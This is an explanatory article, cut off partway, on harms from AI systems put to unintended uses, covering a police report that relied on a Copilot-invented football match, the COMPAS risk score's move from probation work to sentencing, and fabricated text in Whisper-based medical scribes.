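# Harms from AI systems put to uses their designers did not intend

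## How an AI system comes to be used for something else

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that turns data into an output, such as a score, a prediction, a transcript, an image or a passage of text. Some of the harm from AI systems comes from faults in the software. Some comes from systems that work roughly as designed, when somebody uses them for a decision, a group of people or a purpose that their makers did not have in mind. Courts have sentenced people using a risk score designed for treatment decisions, armed forces have adopted commercial language models, and people have used general chatbots as counsellors. Several organisations usually handle the software before its output reaches anyone, and they may not agree on what it is for.

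The developer of an AI system designs and trains its model or writes its software. The provider, which may also be the developer, puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital, court or police force, uses the system in its own work. An affected person is anyone the system's output has an effect on, including people who have never used or heard of the system. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider offers the system, including the context and conditions that go with it. Downstream use is whatever other people do with a model, dataset or program after its release.

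### One chain, from developer to affected person

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, was planning for a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 24 October it gave a written report to a safety advisory group, a local forum in which public bodies and event organisers discuss public safety. The report stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reports that one interviewee told inspectors the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had denied to the inspectors and to a parliamentary committee that the force used AI for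 the report. He then acknowledged in a letter to MPs that it had, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

The developer of the language model inside Copilot controls the model's training and can measure how often it produces false statements, but cannot know that someone in Birmingham will ask about football supporters. (A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, which may be false.) Microsoft, the provider, controls the product around the model, the warnings and the terms of use, but sees little of what a user does with an answer. The police force, as deployer, knew what the answer was for and could have checked it against a fixture list. Cooke found that some of the report's material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence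 had no part in preparing it. The supporters, who could not get tickets, did not know about the search and had no control over any of these steps.

The effect of the false match on the ban is less clear than some headlines suggested. The group had settled on the ban on 16 October, eight days before the written report. Cooke found that the oral briefing that day did not contain the errors, though he thought the commanders would have had them in mind. The chair then said the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stood. The false match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. Most of the others exaggerated the disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam or the visiting fans' part in it, and he thought confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessments. An account of the software alone would miss nearly all of this, so an analysis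 needs to cover the system in use, which includes the AI component and the people, procedures, incentives, data and institutions that turn its output into consequences.

The deployer, too, can be an organisation made up of people with different responsibilities. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which codes 1,901 AI incidents, defines the deployer as the party that used the system "under its authority", and this includes an organisation that runs a system on other people. By that rule, the deployer in Birmingham is the police force, regardless of who typed the search. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating both a staff member and Guildford, by then the former chief constable. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford is being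 investigated over his scrutiny of the document.

The split between knowledge and control is common. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft funded, describes it across the AI supply chain. Developers know a model's limitations and failure modes but not its eventual uses. Firms in the middle adapt the model to a particular job, which shapes it for the setting where harm occurs, but they often have less technical skill than the developer. The organisation that uses the finished system knows best what it wants from it, but may not know about failures that others found earlier. (The paper calls this organisation the "user" rather than the deployer, and calls the firms in the middle "deployers".) The paper gives three reasons why this knowledge is not passed on: companies keep it confidential, a company may not realise that it has created a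 risk, and some risks arise only when components from different companies interact.

Cobbe and colleagues called this the "accountability horizon" in 2023, a term that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as the limited view that each actor has beyond its contractual partners. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how this happens with system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives along with the user's question. Several organisations in one chain can each add their own system prompt, and each can see only what it added. A deployer may therefore be testing a product whose behaviour depends on instructions the deployer has never read. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) also finds that AI supply chains often have little documentation of what lies upstream or downstream.

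### What can change while the software stays the same

Not a line of code has to change for a use to change. Four things around the code can:

- The user. In an example from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a risk tool adopted to keep people out of jail passes, after a local election, to a government that wants to keep them in.
- The purpose. Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, that AI software for designing medicines could also propose highly toxic substances.
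- The population or setting. A self-driving car whose training data came from Sweden may fail to recognise a kangaroo in Australia, as Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out.
- The scale. A flaw that could hurt at most 42 people in one small community can hurt vastly more once the same system runs worldwide.

These changes rarely happen one at a time. In the jail example, the election changes both the user and the purpose. Tan and colleagues give another case in which the purpose changes, and the stakes rise with it. A program that scores pupils' writing slightly inaccurately does little damage when it is used to give feedback on ungraded homework, but the same inaccuracy in a national exam can deprive a pupil of a university place. The error rate is the same in both uses, so a developer who reports it truthfully still tells the exam board very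 little about whether to use the program.

The drug-design experiment is the clearest of the four cases, because researchers changed the system's purpose in order to expose the danger. Knowledge of what harms the body is useful both for avoiding harm and for causing it. Some researchers have looked for a remedy in the data that such models learn from. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2023), which cites the experiment, is one example.

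Tan and colleagues define misapplication risk as the risk that "an ideal system" poses when people use it for a purpose, or in a manner, that its creators did not intend. The word "ideal" separates this risk from those that better engineering of the model would remove. Their example is a driver who treats a semi-autonomous car as fully autonomous and takes both hands off the wheel.

In their account, the size of the risk depends on whether an organisation can prevent, detect and stop misuse. The car could slow to a halt when the driver lets go of the wheel or leaves the seat, although drivers have found ways round such devices. A company that sells image analysis could use software to flag inputs typical of a forbidden application, then close the customer's account. These measures assume that the provider still controls access to the model. If a developer releases a model's trained parameters,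 known as open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer has no account to close. Even a company that runs the model itself may lack access to the customer data that would reveal the use. Tan and colleagues expect most misuse to go unnoticed where detection depends on whistleblowers and journalists. In the Birmingham case, a Sunday newspaper questioned the report's accuracy a month after the force had handed it over.

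### Repurposing, function creep, misuse and malfunction

People use the following terms loosely, but the differences between them determine who was responsible for what. Repurposing is any use of a system for something other than its intended purpose, harmful or not. Function creep is a gradual change of use that attracts little notice and is open to dispute. Misuse is use contrary to the intended purpose or the provider's terms, whether malicious, careless or well meant. It is reasonably foreseeable misuse if the provider could have expected it from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A malfunction is a failure at the intended task.

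In the football match case, the search assistant malfunctioned by returning a fixture that was never played, since looking up fixtures is ordinary work for a search assistant. If that were all, responsibility would lie mostly upstream. But somebody then put the answer, unchecked, into a risk report for a public body, which looks like careless misuse, at least if the provider had warned against relying on the product for anything important. So the case involves both malfunction and misuse, and the harm would not have happened without both. It would also count as repurposing if Copilot's purpose excluded police intelligence, which is surprisingly hard to establish. It would be function creep only if officers had gradually moved from harmless look-ups to intelligence work without anyone deciding that they should.

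The second example involves no malfunction. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, mentions software that controls workers' access to company grounds and is later used to track their attendance, or to check whether they wear masks and keep their distance. This is repurposing, but it is not misuse in the contractual sense if the AI company itself supplies the new function, as some did during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is also function creep if the employer slips into the new use gradually, for example by consulting the gate records when somebody is late, then every week, then at every appraisal, but not if the employer announces the new purpose and debates it with the staff.

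Koops (2021) noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but that nobody had written a paper about the concept. *The concept of function creep* starts from the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, meaning what the system is supposed to do. Function creep, by its definition, transforms that activity without people noticing, and is open to dispute for that reason. The change looks like a little more of the same but is a change in kind. Because it passed unnoticed, people have not yet debated whether it was acceptable. In Koops's account, the term is deliberately pejorative, because whoever uses it asserts that a line has been crossed and demands that debate.

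In 2009, Dahl and Sætnan, writing about the police DNA databases of Norway and of England and Wales, defined *function creep* more broadly than Koops, as changes in, and especially additions to, the use of a technology. Their definition includes even expansions that everybody noticed and approved. Koops's seems more useful because it identifies what is wrong with expansions that go unnoticed. One difficulty with it, raised in an entry on function creep from a digital ethics course in Utrecht, is who determines what a system's proper activity is.

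Kornweitz argues that face recognition and similar systems are "built to be repurposed", and that the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. In his view, calling each new function "creep" treats a normal condition as an exception and credits designers with a control over use that they never had. He adds a case that Koops's definition does not cover. The UN World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence services. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would suspect them of passing data to the United States. According to the Programme, Palantir had no access to the data. The mere possibility of a new use put people in danger, even though nothing in the processing had changed.

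The Syrian case does show that a definition tied to what a system actually does will miss some harms. The larger objection, that function creep is common, does not count against Koops's definition, which contains no claim that it is rare. Kornweitz does undermine the belief that careful design settles how a system will be used. If repurposing is what adaptable software is for, neither its seller nor its buyer can treat a harmful new use as a complete surprise. He goes too far, though, when he describes researchers who exposed racial bias in a health-risk algorithm as "effectively using function creep". They audited the system, and a term broad enough to cover audits would no longer distinguish anything.

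### Three traps for designers

Competent designers keep failing to plan for changes of use, even though such changes are common. Selbst and colleagues attribute this failure to abstraction, the basic computer science practice of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Writing for researchers who try to make machine learning fair, they name five traps. The formalism trap (treating a mathematical definition of fairness as complete) and the solutionism trap (never asking whether technology is the answer) matter less here. The other three directly concern changes of use.

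The framing trap is the failure to model the entire system over which a social criterion such as fairness has to hold. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with the risk scores that some American courts use before trial. The software estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, but the court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. A developer might guarantee that certain score thresholds keep racial disparity below some limit. That guarantee would hold only if judges followed the scores.

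A court can treat two groups unequally even when the software it uses is fair by its own measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 20 per cent of defendants in each group, so that the disparity is zero. The judge accepts every recommendation for the second group. In the first group, she follows every recommendation to detain but also detains one in ten of the people the tool would release. She therefore detains 28 per cent of the first group (20 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 80) and 20 per cent of the second. Judging Copilot's suitability for police work from its accuracy alone would be the same kind of mistake, because accuracy doesn't measure whether anyone checks the answers.

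The portability trap is the mistake of carrying a solution into another social context without seeing that it may mislead or do harm there. Programmers learn to prize code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this, because predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee can all be coded as the same task of sorting cases into two classes. Selbst and colleagues take their best example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French-made light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how rural villages might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. Statisticians do have methods for moving a model between settings, but these treat the new setting as a shift in the joint distribution of the model's input features and the outcomes it predicts. They may well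 handle unfamiliar inputs, but they don't account for social arrangements such as who pays for a generator. Even moving a system between two courts in the same country can be an instance of the trap if local concerns about fairness differ.

Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a new technology changes the "behaviors and embedded values of the pre-existing system", in this case the institution that adopts the tool. A judge who sees a score before she decides may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it, and her response may change after a year of seeing scores every day. Defendants who fill in a questionnaire about their friends' arrests have reason to lie, which makes the tool's data unreliable. The institution's values can also change when risk scores pass from bail to sentencing, because the scores measure dangerousness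 and so favour incapacitation, one of at least seven accepted reasons for punishment, over reasons that nobody has quantified, such as rehabilitation. This is one way for function creep to happen without anybody deciding on it, as the institution adapts to the tool.

Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often designers fall into these traps. They acknowledge that modeling every person and rule around a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction, so they recommend a boundary that includes at least one social element along with the technical ones. For a pretrial score, the judge is an obvious choice, but designers can include the judge only if they know that a judge will use the score.

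### Why the designers' intent is hard to fix

The designer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many different products, often does not know how it will be used. "A use the designers did not intend" therefore has a fairly clear meaning for a pretrial risk score but a much less clear one for an assistant offered for all kinds of questions. Providers publish usage policies, the contractual rules on what customers may do, but these mostly set outer limits. In Microsoft's Copilot terms for individuals, for example, users agree to obey the law and not to violate anyone's rights. Nearly everything people do at work falls within those limits, so such terms do not show which uses the provider intended.

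Microsoft did state a purpose for Copilot. Windows Central reported that the terms described it as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. Under that wording, the Birmingham search was clearly misuse. The terms apparently dated from 24 October 2025, which happened to be the day of the police report. But Office Watch pointed out that the phrase appeared only in the terms for individuals, so it may not have bound a police force. When the wording drew ridicule, a Microsoft spokesperson called it legacy language from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing, an explanation quoted in the title of ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. Microsoft planned to revise its stated purpose to match the new uses customers had found, and a purpose that is revised to fit how people use a product cannot be the standard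 for judging that use.

It can also be unclear whose intent counts. The model's developer, the product's provider and any firm in between may each have a different use in mind, and each may have added instructions that the others cannot see. With AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, even the user may not have chosen the particular thing the software ends up doing. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the human user sets, from the means, which the agent selects. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under EU law, a downstream firm becomes the new provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Such a rule can apply only if the system had an intended purpose to begin with.

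It is easier to establish what uses a provider could have expected than what it intended, and evidence of what it could have expected accumulates over time. After the Birmingham affair, West Midlands Police barred AI from similar intelligence work. The inspectorate's final report, summarised in Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), recommended national guidance on AI in police intelligence and firm checks on anything produced with its help. The force and its inspectors were setting limits on the product's use, after the event, that it had come without. In October 2026, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that a senior officer in another force, Derbyshire, is under investigation for allegedly using the assistant to make decisions in criminal cases. Microsoft now has reason to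 expect police to use Copilot, whatever it first intended.

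## A risk score built for treatment decisions and used in sentencing

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a questionnaire-based tool that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its intended purpose is easier to establish than Copilot's because its designer described it in court. Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded the company Northpointe in 1989 and built the tool for the corrections industry. Northpointe developed it in the late 1990s to help staff plan and manage cases, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

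The software uses 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, about topics such as fights at school and friends who take drugs, and criminal records supply the rest. It produces a set of risk scores from one to ten and a separate assessment of needs such as housing, work and addiction treatment. A probation officer can use the risk score to decide how closely to supervise someone and the needs assessment to choose a programme. Northpointe keeps the formula secret, but it appears to be simpler than the tool's fame in debates about AI would suggest. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that attempts to reconstruct the formula point to something close to a linear regression, in which each factor adds or subtracts points.

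### From the probation office to the courtroom

In 2012 the Wisconsin Department of Corrections introduced COMPAS across the state. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, reported that Jared Hoy, a department official, described the system in 2012 as a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which officers could use the scores at every "decision point". One of those points came after a felony conviction, when the department attached the COMPAS assessment to the presentence report, the confidential file that a judge reads before passing sentence. Judges therefore saw output from the same software that corrections officers used, but had a different decision to make.

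Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and the defence agreed. But Judge James Babler had seen that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime. In February 2013 he called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", overturned the plea deal and imposed two years in state prison. When Zilly appealed, a public defender called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing and had "wanted to stay away from the courts", but had "gradually softened" as he realised how many decisions courts make. He still disliked COMPAS being the sole evidence for a decision. Babler then cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score.

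Northpointe's founder had therefore foreseen the tool's use in sentencing and partly accepted it. He and Wells had sold the company in 2011, so the person who knew most about the tool's purpose no longer owned it. Wisconsin was better placed to stop the use, and it did so temporarily by leaving the scores out of presentence reports while its supreme court considered the case of Eric Loomis.

### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed and forbade

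Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The presentence report with these ratings included a warning against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still cited the ratings as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to eleven years, six in confinement.

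Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not examine a secret formula, because the score described a group rather than him, and because it took his gender into account. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence but limited the use of the score. A judge may consult it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live under supervision in the community, and when setting the conditions of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, may not treat it as the determinative factor on supervision in the community, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

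- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether the tool rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing, but for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

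The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. When the alternative to prison is probation, a judge who decides that a man is too dangerous to live in the community has also decided to imprison him. The court relied on the requirement that judges justify a sentence with reasons independent of the score. Horne had said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that he gave it "little or no weight". He may well have been right, but a defendant cannot test such a statement. Babler, asked to reconsider a sentence in a similar case, estimated that the score had added six months.

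There is also reason to doubt that the warnings would change much. Loomis's report already included a warning not to use the scores to set the sentence, but the prosecutor used them that way at the hearing. A presentence report exists to help a judge choose a sentence, so including a score that is no use for that purpose invites misuse, however clear the label. The justices largely agreed with Loomis's expert about whether the tool suits sentencing. They called it "a poor fit" for determining the length and severity of a sentence, because sentences also serve to punish and deter, and the score has no bearing on either. Equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, announced the ruling in a notice titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, under the words "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

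### One set of errors under two decisions

A risk score's errors can do more harm in sentencing than in treatment decisions, even if the score is equally good at both. In an invented example, a tool flags 300 people as high risk, and 120 of them do not go on to reoffend. If the flag brings a place on a treatment programme, those 120 people get places they do not need. That matters where places are scarce, and a judge in Napa County, California, told ProPublica that filling them with people who do not need them is "foolish". If the flag brings six extra months in custody, the difference Babler described, the same 120 people serve a combined 60 extra years.

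The tool is equally accurate in treatment decisions and in sentencing, just as the homework-scoring program was equally accurate when it scored a national exam. It is correct for 60 per cent of the people it flags, close to the 61 per cent ProPublica found for COMPAS in Broward County, Florida.

Using the score for sentencing instead of treatment also changes where the cutoff for high risk should fall. If leaving out someone who needs treatment is four times as bad as wasting a place, it makes sense to flag anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 20 per cent, because above that point four times the chance of reoffending exceeds the chance of not reoffending. If jailing someone needlessly is four times as bad as wrongly leaving them free, the cutoff rises to 80 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the general point that choosing a threshold is a normative matter that data cannot settle.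 A court that uses a treatment service's "high risk" label also adopts the service's choice of threshold, probably without knowing that anyone made one. *Code is law*, which reanalyses ProPublica's data, finds that COMPAS predictions favour jailing over release. A tendency to overestimate risk is easier to defend when the worst result is unnecessary counselling.

Errors of this kind also fell unevenly by race. ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County with new charges over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had labelled 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe rejected the analysis and, according to Selbst and colleagues, argued that the test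 was fair because it was equally accurate for both groups. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) gives the company some support, finding no racial disparity in reoffending within risk groups over short follow-up periods. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both measures when the groups reoffend at different recorded rates. This dispute over fairness measures would exist even if COMPAS had been used only in probation. The change of purpose affects what a wrong label leads to. Broward County used the scores for release before trial and not for sentencing, so ProPublica's percentages do not show how much extra prison time anyone served. Pruss (2021) observed that most of the concern about values in these tools had centred on fairness measures. Equalising the error rates would change how the 60 years in the example are distributed,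 but would not reduce the total.

### What the score never estimated

The 180 people whom the tool flagged correctly would also serve six extra months each, or 90 years in all, and a judge couldn't tell from the forecast whether that time would do any good.

A judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how much an intervention, such as treatment or extra custody, would lower a person's chance of reoffending. A risk score is at best an estimate of that chance under ordinary supervision. Two men might each have a 60 per cent chance of reoffending and so get the same score. Drug treatment would lower the first man's chance to 30 per cent, and custody would do nothing for him. For the second, treatment would do nothing and custody would lower the chance to 40 per cent. The tool doesn't flag a third man, whose chance is 40 per cent. Treatment would cut his chance to 5 per cent, a larger reduction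 than either of the others could get.

The difference can even be negative. The Wisconsin justices cited an American Bar Association warning that placing low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones may make the low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend. Custody prevents most crime outside the prison while it lasts, but it could raise or lower the risk of reoffending after release.

The score does not estimate the effect of treatment either. Corrections staff supplement it with the needs assessment and a working theory, known as risk-need-responsivity, that higher-risk people should receive more intensive programmes. The theory is open to doubt, but it connects the forecast to the decision. When courts began using the score in sentencing, no comparable link came with it. The problem therefore goes beyond the portability trap of an unfamiliar setting, because even a score that predicted perfectly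 in Wisconsin's courts would leave *p*₁ unknown.

Estimating *p*₁ requires a different kind of study. Nobody can observe the same person both jailed and free, and comparing prisoners with people on probation is misleading because judges chose who received each sentence. Researchers instead look for cases where something close to chance influenced the sentence. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) revisits one such case, which Green and Winik studied in 2010. Courts in the District of Columbia randomly assigned 1,003 defendants on drug-related charges to judges. Some judges pass longer sentences than others, so researchers can estimate the effect of the sentences by comparing later arrests across the judges' caseloads.

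Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, estimated the effect of custody on reoffending in Virginia. They compared nonviolent offenders just above and just below a cutoff in the state's risk score, who were nearly alike except in the sentence the guidelines recommended. On balance, custody reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This evidence covers only people near one cutoff in one state, but it counts against the view that prison simply increases reoffending. The estimate came from a separate analysis of sentences and their results, and no defendant's risk score included it. *Triage Score* (2026) proposes a "counterfactual" instrument, one concerned with what would happen under different decisions. It draws on a randomised trial in Utah in which some judges saw an existing risk score and others did not.

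### Whether judges do better with a score

The best argument for using COMPAS in sentencing is that judges already predict reoffending by intuition. The Wisconsin justices made this argument. They thought a judge should have as much information as possible, and that the score would be only one item among many.

Evidence from bail hearings suggests that an algorithm can predict risk better than judges do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48 per cent risk. In simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. But those judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A sentencing judge who is lenient with a high-risk 19-year-old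 may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that youth reduces blame. The algorithm was also much more elaborate than COMPAS. Other researchers compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a simple pretrial score in wide use, and found that the score, rather than the judges, recommended cash bail too readily.

Evidence from Virginia bears on the second half of this defence. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began using a risk score to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just on the low-risk side of the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and had sentences about 23 per cent shorter, than those just on the other side. The score was only one input, since judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, but it did affect sentences. Time in custody shifted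 from people with low scores to people with high ones, while the total stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less as the years passed. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. These results are a problem for this defence because Virginia adopted its score for sentencing from the start, and there is no obvious reason to expect a tool borrowed from the probation office to do better.

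Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, whose age raises their scores. If judges had followed the score fully, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. In the courts where the score had most influence, however, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on this research to warn that reducing bias in the scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use", an instance of the framing trap.

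In Pennsylvania, judges hardly used their tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and several officials about a sentencing instrument introduced in 2020. Judges called it "useless" and "a waste of time". After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the display to a box suggesting that the judge seek additional information. Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached took part, but the commission's early data also showed no effect on sentencing. The evidence from Wisconsin is thin. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a student thesis by Loudermilk Bhatia (2024), found that COMPAS risk level may not correspond to sentence length. In the first randomised field trial of the PSA, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendations 70 per cent of the time but made no fewer errors than judges who never saw it.

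Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" and that fears of judges deferring blindly to machines look exaggerated. They are right about the averages, but Virginia's net effect of zero included people who served longer because of their scores, and Zilly would have been one of them. The finding weakens the case for using the scores in sentencing as much as the case against it, since a score that judges mostly ignore cannot be replacing their guesswork.

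### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

Wisconsin still uses COMPAS daily, mainly for what Brennan designed it to do. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) records 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025. Staff use them to set supervision levels, assign people to programmes and respond to violations. The same software suite also helps staff prepare presentence reports, and *Code is law* lists Wisconsin among the states whose judges receive COMPAS predictions. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines another use, testing whether the scores predict misconduct inside a New Mexico jail rather than crime after release. The jail's managers commissioned this check and repeated it when the jail's population changed. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*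 shows why such checks matter. Across 131,899 assessments, the LS/CMI, a widely used rival to COMPAS developed in Canada, predicted reoffending in Minnesota only weakly to moderately.

Since 1 July 2025, the Virginia Code's *Section 19.2-11.14* (2025) has required a judicial officer or other responsible person to make every decision on pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. No such decision may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants can challenge a tool's prediction with any objection the law already permits. The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) traces the human-oversight requirement to a recommendation from the governor, Glenn Youngkin.

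This would have made no difference to Zilly or Loomis, each of whom had a human judge. The section also doesn't require anyone to ask whether a tool's makers built it for the decision at hand, a question the *Loomis* warnings do at least mention. An earlier text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), barred decisions made "solely" on a tool's output, a test Babler and Horne could also have met. Another draft before the Virginia General Assembly would have required a written record of the prediction and of the official's reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. With such a record, Zilly's lawyer could have seen how much the score had counted at the original sentencing, instead of learning it from the judge nine months later.

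## A general speech-to-text model used for medical records

AI scribes record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the note for the patient's record. Wisconsin got COMPAS from the company that built it, but a hospital that buys a scribe may depend on a model whose developer it has never dealt with. One widely used scribe grew out of Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released with open weights in September 2022. OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. The card, which appears on Hugging Face's *Whisper* page, where developers download the model, lists AI researchers as the main intended users, though OpenAI thought other developers might find Whisper useful, especially for English. OpenAI recommended "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" but acknowledged that nobody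 can restrict a released model to its "intended" uses.

Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, adapted the speech-to-text model Whisper for clinics. According to *How Nabla uses Whisper* (Nabla, 2024), this took three years, $5 million and 7,000 hours of annotated recordings of medical encounters. In October 2024, an Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the resulting medical scribe, for an estimated 7 million visits. Two days later, Nabla gave higher figures of 45,000 clinicians and 9 million encounters. OpenAI developed Whisper, Nabla provides the scribe, and the health systems deploy it.

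It is debatable whether a medical note falls under OpenAI's warning. Whisper does the same job in a clinic as anywhere else, and a doctor still decides on the treatment. Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, defended AI scribes on the second ground, telling reporters that "doctors make any final decisions" on matters such as prescribing (CP24, 2026). But doctors write notes so that they or others can use them to decide on treatment months later, when nobody may remember what the patient said.

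### How a transcriber writes sentences nobody spoke

Whisper has an encoder, which converts audio into numbers that represent the sound, and a decoder, which writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The decoder favours tokens that are likely given both the sound and the words it has already written. The choice depends mostly on the sound when someone speaks clearly, but a pause contains little information, so the decoder then relies mainly on the preceding words, much like a chatbot continuing a sentence. The finished transcript doesn't show which words were produced this way.

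OpenAI offers roughly this explanation in the model card, as a hypothesis, and also blames the training data. It trained the first version on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text that nobody had carefully checked against the audio. Some of the phrases Whisper invents, such as "Thank you for watching!", seem to come from online videos. OpenAI trained a later version, large-v3, mostly on transcripts produced by its predecessor, so it may have learned some of that model's invented text too.

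The risk should therefore be higher for people who pause a lot, such as people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and perhaps very old people and those speaking a second language. Consultations also include silences while the doctor examines the patient or types.

### What *Careless Whisper* measured

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, in *Careless Whisper*, a study presented in 2024, tested how often Whisper invents text. They used nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speakers with aphasia and a control group without it. The interviewees talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each, ten seconds long on average. Of these, 5,335 came from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. (One of the researchers,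 Hilke Schellmann, also co-wrote the Associated Press story, so the two are not independent.)

The text Whisper invented tended to change from one run to the next, so the team used those changes to avoid reading every transcript. They ran the clips through Whisper in April and May 2023 and looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than a human transcript. In one clip, someone says "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both times, Whisper added a recipe, first with softened butter in a mixing bowl and then with sticks dipped in egg wash.

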